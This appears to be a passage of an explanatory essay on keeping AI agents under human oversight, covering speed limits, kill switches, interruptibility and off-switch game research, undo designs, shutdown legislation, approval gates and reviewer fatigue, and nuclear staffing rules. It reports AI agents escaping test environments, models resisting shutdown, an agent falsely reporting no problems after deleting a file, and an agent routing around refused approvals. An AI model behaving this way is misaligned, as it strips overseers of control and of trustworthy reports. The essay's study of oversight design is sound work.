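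It probably is as a way to slow AI down. Its value for oversight depends on whether evaluators can reach a judgement within 14 days and whether the company would hold the model back if that judgement was bad. If a proper evaluation takes 40 days, a 14-day wait is too short, like the server company's five-minute undo period.

### When slowing down costs too much

People often use AI systems for their speed, so one objection to a speed limit is that it gives up some of that benefit. Suppose one flagged change in 100 is harmful, and each harmful change that the overseer reaches too late costs customers $2,000. Slowing the server agent from 600 to 400 changes an hour prevents about nine late reviews an hour, which saves roughly $185. The company gives up 200 changes an hour, so on these figures the limit is worthwhile unless the average change is worth more than about 93 cents. Tidying old log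 files is probably worth less than that, but restarting a failed payment system is worth far more. The objection therefore holds for particular actions more often than for a whole system, and the company can exempt those actions from the limit.

Delay can also kill people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so slower medical research has victims, though usually nobody can name them in advance. An implanted defibrillator that waited for a doctor's approval would be useless, and an agent defending a hospital's network may have to disconnect an infected computer within seconds. A limit that makes such a system wait for a person is wrong if the harm from waiting would occur before the person could respond and the fast action can do only limited damage. Disconnecting one computer usually does limited damage, but disconnecting every computer in an intensive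 care unit does not, so the agent could have permission to isolate three machines at once and need a person's decision for a fourth. Knight's losses show why a fast system still needs a limit on size, and a firm-wide threshold would not have slowed its ordinary trades.

One objection to speed limits is that rivals may refuse to slow down. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one he recommends for everyone, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competitive pressure. The objection is strong when a slowdown would use up a company's or country's lead and being overtaken would be dangerous. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. A single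 wait of 60 days fits within that, but Lifland's estimate of a total delay of up to five months would use most of a six-month lead. Lifland concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China, because he thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to slow China down, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees.

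This argument from the race between states doesn't apply to the server company. If a competitor's agent makes 600 changes an hour and the company's makes 400, the company may lose some customers, but the competitor's lead makes no one less safe. A rule that binds every firm again answers the company's complaint. The SEC's 2010 halts, for example, applied on all US stock markets at once, so no exchange could win business by letting a halted stock keep trading.

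## Stopping and undoing what an AI system does

A slower agent gives its overseer more time to decide, but her decision helps only if she can stop the agent or reverse what it did. People call almost any means of doing this a "kill switch", so the term covers four functions: pausing a system, halting it in a safe state, withdrawing its access and undoing its effects. These functions need different preparation and fail in different ways.

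*Pausing* suspends an agent's actions but keeps its place in the task so it can resume later. The provider has to build a checkpoint into the software around the agent, where a pause signal can hold back the next action. A mistaken pause usually does little harm, so an overseer acting alone or an automatic monitor should be able to trigger one. The main danger is leaving work half done. If the server agent has cancelled an old database password but hasn't yet given the new one to the programs that need it, a pause locks customers out.

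*Halting in a safe state* ends the task and leaves the servers in a condition that can last without the agent. This requires *interruptibility*, which means that people can halt a system at any time without the halt itself causing serious harm. A self-driving car that can only stop dead in the fast lane is not interruptible. The server agent's provider can group related changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. A halt in the middle of the password change would then restore the old password. The overseer should be able to order such a halt without asking anyone, but the company needs staff ready to take over the work. This kind of halt fails if the shutdown routine depends on the faulty agent to carry it out.

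*Withdrawing access* cancels the passwords, keys and connections that the agent uses, so its further attempts to act fail even if it ignores a stop command. The company must already have given each copy of the agent its own account and listed those accounts where no copy can alter the list, because copies running under unlisted accounts will carry on. Often only a security administrator or the provider can cancel access, and an overseer who has to find one of them in the middle of the night hardly has this function. If another system, such as billing, shares the agent's account, cancelling the account stops that system too.

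Unlike the other functions, *undoing* reverses harm that has already happened. It needs a record of how things were before. The overseer should be able to undo a single change. Restoring a whole server, however, also discards what colleagues and customers have done since, so that decision probably belongs to someone who can consult them. The overseer should pause the agent before undoing anything, because an agent still working on its task may treat the restored setting as a fault and change it again.

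### Agents that learn from being stopped

A stop function can also gradually lose its effect if the agent keeps learning while people use the function. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect numerical rewards. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down outdoors and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going out is therefore worth about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. In other circumstances, an agent might learn to disable its stop button.

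Roughly, they call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions during learning do not prevent it from eventually acting as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether an agent qualifies depends on how it estimates the value of an action. The learning rules they examine all add the immediate reward to the estimated value of what comes next, but they measure the second part differently:

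- *Q-learning* uses the best next action available. Once the robot is outside, that is carrying a box, so going out keeps its value of 1 however often it rains. Q-learning is safely interruptible.
- *Sarsa* uses the next action the robot actually takes, including a forced shutdown. The value of going out falls to 0.5, so Sarsa is not safely interruptible.
- *Safe Sarsa*, a modified version, uses an action drawn from the robot's own way of choosing, even when a person has imposed a different one. This small change is enough to make it safely interruptible.

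The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, so the button cannot work every time from the start. In one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong allow, a press works 90% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99% after 10,000. A designer can start with a more reliable button, but the agent then explores more slowly. A company can avoid this condition by finishing the agent's training before adding the stop function.

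Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of through such value estimates, can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers now train language models mostly with methods of this kind, so the result does not automatically apply to them. Scheduled stops are another open problem. If the company halts the server agent every night at two, the agent should not begin a long data transfer at 1:55. But an agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare for a stop, so safe interruptibility in this technical sense does not ensure that a halt leaves the servers in a safe state.

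### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass her, propose the action and let her decide, or switch itself off. Suppose the server agent is considering a change that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

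1. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0.
2. If the agent defers to a perfect judge, she allows the change only when it is good. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.
3. If she errs with probability e, a good change goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e.
4. Deferring therefore beats acting only if 6 − 10e is more than 2, which means that e must be below 0.4.

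The agent's incentive to defer thus depends on the overseer's competence. If a good change gains as much as a bad one loses, and the agent estimates that a change is more likely good than bad, deferring helps only if the overseer makes fewer mistakes than the agent would make by going ahead. If the agent correctly estimates a 95% chance that the change is good, an overseer who errs 10% of the time gives it no reason to wait. In this model, a company that exhausts its overseer also weakens the agent's reason to let her intervene. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child a big red off switch.

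"The Off-Switch Game" also analyses a case in which the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring to the person is then σ²S − |μ|C, where S measures how quickly the person's probability of allowing an action rises with its value, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty makes deferring more attractive. A designer could therefore encourage deference by making the robot very unsure of itself, but a robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants does its job worse.

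Later work has narrowed the result. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models an AI that has information the person lacks. Even when the person is perfectly rational, an AI assisting her sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because she may stop a good action that looks bad to her. Letting the two communicate in a limited way can, surprisingly, make the AI defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a finding by the researcher Carey that a robot with wrong assumptions about the person's values or rationality can also resist correction.

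*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the game assumes an AI that already tries to serve the person, and nobody knows how to build one reliably. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing the modified goal accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proves that a small set of goals is enough to make an agent accept shutdown in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances, which fits the case of an agent halfway through changing a password.

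A study by Schlatter and colleagues, which *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites, found that some leading models resist shutdown when their tasks are incomplete. Until someone can show that an agent will reliably defer to a stop command, the provider should put the stop function where the agent cannot access it.

### Making actions reversible

*Reversibility* is the degree to which people can undo an action's effects, at what cost and for how long. Designers can increase it in several ways:

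- *Staged changes.* The agent works on a separate version, and nothing reaches the real files until someone accepts it. Undoing is then as easy as throwing the draft away, but an urgent repair has to wait for acceptance too.
- *Snapshots.* The system saves its state at intervals and can return to an earlier one. This works for changes that have already taken effect, but it also removes good work done since.
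- *Compensating actions.* A new action offsets the old one, such as a refund for a wrong charge. Often this is the only option once an effect has reached another organisation, and it may be incomplete. The customer may already have paid an overdraft fee.
- *Delayed sending.* The system holds a message or payment for a few minutes before it leaves. Cancelling it in that time is a perfect undo, and afterwards the delay is no help.

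No design can make every action reversible. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make a stranger forget a leaked medical record. It also can't reverse an injury, or a decision that someone made after reading a false alert. An overseer can prevent such harm only before the agent acts.

For the changes that the server overseer can undo, a longer undo period helps more than almost anything else. If the provider extends it from five minutes to 30, the lateness formula for her queue gives exp(−10 × 0.5), so the share of reviews that finish too late falls from about 43% to 0.7%, or one late review every five hours. Without the extension, the company would have to slow the agent from 600 changes an hour to 80 to get the same share. The longer period also helps with unflagged changes, because a change can still be undone if a customer complains after 20 minutes.

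However, a longer undo period requires the provider to keep old versions for longer. In half an hour the agent also makes 300 further changes, some of which may depend on the one the overseer wants to reverse, so the undo command has to show her what else would break. A longer period also doesn't shorten the time during which a bad change does damage. She still takes six minutes on average to finish reviewing a flag, so a bad change can cause a six-minute outage before she reverses it.

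### What 290 reports show about lost files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most concern coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's own computer. Harm was confirmed in 158 reports, another 49 demonstrated a way to attack, and the remaining 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. Among the incidents and attacks for which the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total, 17% partial), 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. These figures show that many users had no working undo when they needed one. They do not show how often agents destroy files, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss.

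The agents were poor at noticing the damage. Where their reaction was known, 68% carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one erased a file and then reported that no problems had occurred. The software that carries out an agent's commands was a factor in 218 of the reports, compared with 168 for the AI model and 105 for the user. This software often blocks commands by their wording, so an agent that cannot use one delete command can use another. Ordinary version histories offer similarly weak protection, because they are usually stored in a folder that the agent can delete.

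Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a file system that tracks what commands do to files, whatever their wording:

1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the files as if the change had taken effect.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command changed.
3. If the list contains a surprise, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned steps.
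4. At the end, the user accepts or discards the remaining changes. The agent cannot accept its own.

Reading a secret file is different, because no later step can reverse it, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens one.

The researchers tested the design on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code failed ten of them. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job, including one case where a script copied the source code folder and then deleted it. The original files survived in all 11 tasks because YoloFS only staged the changes. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% against 98%) and needed the user's attention less than half as often.

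These are good results for a design that requires so little of users, but the test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. No person reviewed the staged changes, so the tests show that a user could have rescued the source folder but do not show whether a busy user would have. YoloFS also protects only files, so emails, payments and changes to remote databases need their own undo functions.

### The dispute over shutdown powers

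In 2026 politicians began to argue over whether governments should be able to order a shutdown. One reason was that agents had escaped control in company tests. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, OpenAI reported in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their agents had also hacked companies during tests.

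*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes bills that members of both parties introduced in the US Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers throttle, suspend or shut down systems that risk catastrophic damage. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the US standards institute develop guidelines for controlling agents. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let the government shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security (Okoone, *MPs propose establishing a legal "kill switch" for rogue AI systems*).

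The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" in September. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) reports the Cabinet Office's view that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that such a switch would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

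This reasoning is sound for a system that runs abroad, but a power to shut down data centres in Britain could still stop a system that was doing damage from there. A better objection is that many organisations now depend on the same few models. McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world. A minister who knew that hospitals would lose a system they relied on might hesitate until it was too late. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports the related argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

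In October the government sought other powers, proposing a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and "step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Inspection could reveal that a company has no working stop function, but it would not let anyone stop a system in an emergency.

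According to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order in September for new AI safety rules that revived parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch. The order does not yet require a kill switch. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order asks experts to consider one alongside independent audits.

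The experts will have to decide who must prepare for a shutdown as well as who may order it. An official may have the legal power to stop a system, but the order works only if the developer can find and disable every copy. Stopping the system is safe only if the hospitals and companies that use it have kept another way to do the work.

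## Approval points before risky actions

An overseer cannot undo the leak of a medical record, so she has to stop that kind of harm in advance. An *approval gate* is a point at which the system must wait for a person's decision before it acts. If the server company put one in front of every flagged change, the overseer would make her decision before the change happened. But the flags would still queue, so flagged changes would take effect six minutes late on average, and she would have to make 240 decisions in an eight-hour shift.

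### How a gate works

1. *The proposed action.* The agent issues a command, such as one to delete a table of inactive accounts, and the software around it intercepts the command before it runs. This fails if the agent has another way to act. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes changes to a program and could skip the gate if it held the credential for merging them.
2. *The risk score.* In the system that Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes, fixed rules score the clear cases and an AI model rates the rest from 0 to 100.
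3. *The threshold.* Actions that score below it go ahead, and the others wait. Turan counts a needless interruption as a cost of 1 and a catastrophic action that goes ahead as a cost of 50. On those figures, a review is worth its cost whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 50, provided that the reviewer always catches it.
4. *The pause.* The software saves the agent's place in the task. According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, a designer can make the pause depend on the details of a command. The server agent might pause only for deletions of more than 100 records.
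5. *The request.* The overseer sees a description of the action, often just the command itself.
6. *The decision.* LangChain's software lets her approve the action, edit it or reject it with a reason. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a simple confirmation or hands control back to the person, who can change the details.
7. *The record.* The system stores who approved what, and it should check that the action about to run is the one she approved. *Guarded Commits* points out that GitHub's gates tie an approval to the exact code change but not to the evidence that the reviewer saw. Small faults here can defeat the whole gate. In LangChain's software, the test for whether an action needs review runs again when the agent resumes, and if it gives a different result the second time, the action goes ahead even if the reviewer rejected it.
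8. *No answer.* In LangChain's software, the action stays pending until somebody answers. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a browsing agent that paused on sensitive websites, such as email, when its user became inactive. If the designer lets the action go ahead after a set time, the gate is only a compulsory delay.

If the overseer doesn't answer a request for approval, waiting is usually safest, but an urgent repair request may need to pass to a second person after a few minutes. Requests should also expire. If the overseer approves a deletion at nine in the morning based on what the server held the evening before, she may delete records added overnight.

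### Why more gates can make a system less safe

If reviewers never made mistakes, the safest policy would be to send them every action. Turan models a reviewer who tires instead. Her reliability, the chance that she catches a dangerous action, is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is her capacity, the number she can do before she starts to tire. With C = 25, she catches everything up to the 25th review, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th and only 20% from the 65th onwards. The server overseer would reach her 65th review after a little over two hours. If harmful changes were spread evenly over her shift, she would catch about 35% of them.

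Suppose ten of the 240 flagged changes in a shift are harmful, and the company can rank the flags by risk and send her only the riskiest. The numbers of harmful changes in the smaller groups are invented, but the reliability figures follow from Turan's formula.

| Flags sent to the overseer | Harmful changes among them | Her average reliability | Harmful changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
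| 60 | 8 | 79% | 6.3 |
| 240 | 10 | 35% | 3.5 |

The reviewer does best with 60 of the 240 changes. With only 20, five harmful changes go through unreviewed, and with all 240 she gets so tired that she approves most of the harmful ones. Fatigue also changes when a review is worthwhile. Once her reliability has fallen to 20%, the chance of catastrophe must be above 10%, rather than 2%, to justify a review. That threshold would be higher still if it included how much each review tires her for the next.

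Turan tested the idea on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and used the formula to simulate the reviewer. The safest policy sent 64% of actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 10 or 25, and 72% to one with a capacity of 50. At a capacity of 25, the safest policy let through 42% of the dangerous actions, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action.

Turan stresses that the fatigue curve is assumed, not measured. The 64–72% range would also be a poor target for a company, because Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as needing approval or blocking, and harmful actions are much rarer in ordinary work. At 64–72%, the server agent would produce around 400 requests an hour. More generally, a needless request uses attention that may be needed later for a dangerous one.

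It is also unclear which requests are needless. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated, but real overseers may well differ as much if their employer has never told them what to reject.

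An attacker can exploit reviewers' fatigue by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a gate stopped 88% of routine actions for approval, the attacker had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When the gate stopped only 26%, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions.

### What users do with approval requests

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives it as the reason for introducing auto mode, and reports that users were accepting 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. In auto mode, rules allow the coding agent's low-risk actions, and an AI model decides on the riskier ones instead of the user.

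If 99% of requests are safe, even a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of carelessness. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

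These results support Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse, but not that they begin by catching everything, since most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even when they were fresh. However, each tester met only one such command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. They also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and an overseer responsible for real servers would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a mode that lets its agent work for longer without interruption.

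*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real projects, among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think that habit explains the change better than justified trust, but they had no measure of the code's quality. Improvement in the agents' code could also explain both the extra approvals and the drop in comments.

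For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring", and another reads nothing when a deadline is three hours away. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so practitioners may be less careful than they reported.

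But in the same survey, 77% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This suggests that an approval gate will work better if dangerous requests look different from routine ones.

### Showing effects instead of commands

Requests to approve risky actions often look the same as routine ones. Zhong and colleagues linked 31 of their 290 reports of mishandled files to requests that gave users too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, many of them to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

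A request can also be misleading when every detail in it is accurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent asks to send the auditor a file into which it copied raw invoice rows several steps earlier. The recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

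They tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half the proposed actions were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
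| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers with either of the two fullest displays approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions.

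Better approval requests take about twice as long to answer as requests with the short description. At these speeds, 240 decisions would take 65 minutes with the short description and over two hours if the requests showed the combined effect. A company that improves its requests therefore has even more reason to send fewer of them.

### Gates that use less attention

One way to send fewer approval requests is to require approval only for irreversible actions. OpenAI did roughly this with Operator. Without safeguards, the agent made 13 troublesome mistakes in 100 trial tasks. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases and emails, which reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Operator asked for confirmation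 in 92% of the cases that called for it. It was also meant to refuse some tasks outright, such as trading shares.

This design misses cases where the agent should have asked but did not. It can also miss mistakes that are reversible only in principle. Anyone can correct the date of a reminder, but that only helps if someone notices the error before the patient misses a dose. The design may also miss harm that builds up through steps that each look harmless. Copying the invoice rows, for example, was reversible until the agent sent them.

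Another option is to approve a plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests, so they apparently read the plans. Some of those rejections must concern taste rather than danger. Plans can also leave out details that may matter. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a program. The agent tried to delete copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Someone who approved a plan with that wording would not have known which copies the agent would delete. Any serious action that a plan does not name therefore needs separate approval.

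*Reviewing in batches* means reviewing several requests together. If one faulty routine sets off a dozen flags on the servers, the overseer can identify their common cause once instead of twelve times. But she may overlook one harmful change among eleven harmless ones, and the first change has to wait until the batch is complete. LangChain groups requests by default and requires a separate decision on each, in the order they appear. It now recommends that new agents pause for each action separately.

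The fourth approach is to let a machine check actions first. In auto mode, Claude Code may read files and edit those in the user's project without a check. An AI model applies a quick filter to most other actions and then analyses any that the filter stops. Together, the two stages blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, usually because the checking model classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If nobody is there to ask, the software ends the session.

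OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for its coding agent Codex. The company's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions with the reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it let through, so adding their reflexive approval to the machine check would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

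Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that people examine requests properly once a machine has removed the routine ones. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven, while people who saw only the ten actions that an AI model had referred to them allowed 46%. A third group, which set rules in advance, did even worse.

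Fatigue is unlikely to be the main explanation, because 18 decisions are fewer than Turan's middle capacity of 25. The extra actions often looked helpful. Of those who reviewed each action individually, 88% allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not called for, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Asking people for fewer approvals doesn't help if they don't know which actions to refuse.

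### A gate that a person can answer well

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the server agent would often make such changes. This advice makes sense if the review is rarer, slower and better informed than the one by Anthropic's testers, who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Suppose that three of the 30 flags an hour concern changes that nobody can undo. If the company requires approval only for those, the overseer makes 24 decisions in a shift, or one every 20 minutes. The other 27 changes an hour can take effect as soon as they pass a machine check, with an undo period long enough for her to review them. Each approval request should show her what the change would do, which earlier steps led to it and what she could not restore afterwards.

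The agent also has to respect the overseer's refusal. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from an agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and he could not tell whether it was still respecting his limits. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the overseer refuses to let the agent delete a table of accounts, the agent should not be free to delete all its rows one by one.

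The provider must therefore build a gate that the agent cannot bypass, make requests explain their effects, and let the overseer refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. The deployer must give her a manageable number of requests and a clear standard for refusing them. Making the agent wait for a click is not enough alone to fulfil either one's duty to secure her capacity for oversight. With 240 poorly explained requests a shift, the overseer can stop every flagged change but seldom has the knowledge or attention to do so, and the record still shows that she approved each one. The company can test how well she copes by planting harmful requests both early and late in her shift. If she misses many of them, it must improve the requests or reduce their number before it relies on her approval.

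## Staffing, working hours and fatigue

Even a few well-explained requests an hour need someone awake and free to answer them. Nuclear plants, pipelines and air traffic control have had this problem for decades, and their regulators have set staffing and fatigue rules that an inspector can check.

### Minimum crews

Before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a US reactor needed only one licensed operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set minimum crews in a rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m). It requires a site with one reactor to have two senior operators and two operators on each shift while the reactor runs, and one of each while it is shut down. For larger sites, the minimum depends on both the number of running reactors and how the plant arranges its control rooms. A second running reactor adds one operator if the crew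 controls both from the same room, or a senior operator and two operators if it has its own control room.

A senior operator must always be in the control room of a running reactor, with another licensed person at the controls. While workers load or move fuel in the core, the person supervising them may have no other duties. Plants may depart from required crew numbers only temporarily, under criteria in their technical specifications.

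The NRC takes short gaps seriously. Its *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes how both operators left the control room of the Shearon Harris plant for about four minutes in November 1994, while the plant was at power. A senior operator and three unlicensed trainees remained. One trainee realised that nobody licensed was supervising him, and the senior operator paged an operator to come back. By contrast, if the server overseer takes a half-hour lunch break, 300 changes go through unwatched, and no rule requires her employer to notice.

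A week has 168 hours, so four people working 42 hours each could keep a post filled day and night only if none of them ever fell ill, went on holiday or attended a course. NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) lists as a criterion having enough licensed staff for at least five shift rotations. By that standard, a crew of four requires 20 people, and a company that runs the server agent around the clock needs five employees to keep one overseer on duty.

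### Hours, waivers and records

In 1999, Barry Quigley, who worked at a nuclear plant in the Midwest, petitioned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to limit working hours, and the NRC adopted limits in 2008. Workers at one Midwestern plant had logged more than 50,000 hours of overtime in a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue*.

The current US federal rule, *§ 26.205 Work hours* (eCFR), bars anyone it covers from working more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 or 72 in any seven days. They must have ten hours off between shifts, or eight when a crew is changing its schedule, and a 34-hour break in every nine days. Plants must also either guarantee a minimum number of days off or keep each person's average to 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks. The industry had asked to average over a calendar quarter (Federal Register,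 2011), which would have allowed longer stretches of overwork. Even the six-week average lets someone work 72 hours a week for three weeks if they work 36 hours a week for the next three.

eCFR's *§ 26.207 Waivers and exceptions* lets a plant waive a limit for one person only under strict conditions. A shift manager or senior site manager must decide that the waiver is necessary to prevent or reduce a danger to safety or, for guards, to keep the site secure. A trained supervisor must then assess the worker face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins, taking into account the time of day and at least the past 14 days of work. The plant must record the circumstances, the work, the period and the reasons for both decisions. As far as practicable, it may use waivers only for circumstances it could not reasonably have controlled, which excludes a vacancy left open for months.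 The limits do not apply in a declared emergency.

Plants must keep these records for at least three years under eCFR's *§ 26.203 General provisions*. They must also report each year how many waivers they used and how the waivers were spread among workers, and have a procedure for workers who say they are too tired to work. In the yearly review, plants must also use the hours and waivers to judge whether they employ enough people, so a manager who signs the same waiver every week is producing evidence of understaffing. Using the review this way would suit AI deployers well.

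These limits do not cover everyone whose work affects safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains that the NRC applied them only to people whose mistakes can do harm more directly than an engineer's, since two more people check an engineer's calculation before anyone relies on it. The server overseer belongs in the group the limits cover, because nobody checks her decisions before the undo period ends.

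During the COVID-19 pandemic, the NRC offered exemptions to plants that managed fatigue in other ways. In 2026 it proposed replacing many prescriptive security and fitness-for-duty rules with performance-based ones. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposal would let a plant use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days when outside conditions force its staff to stay on site.

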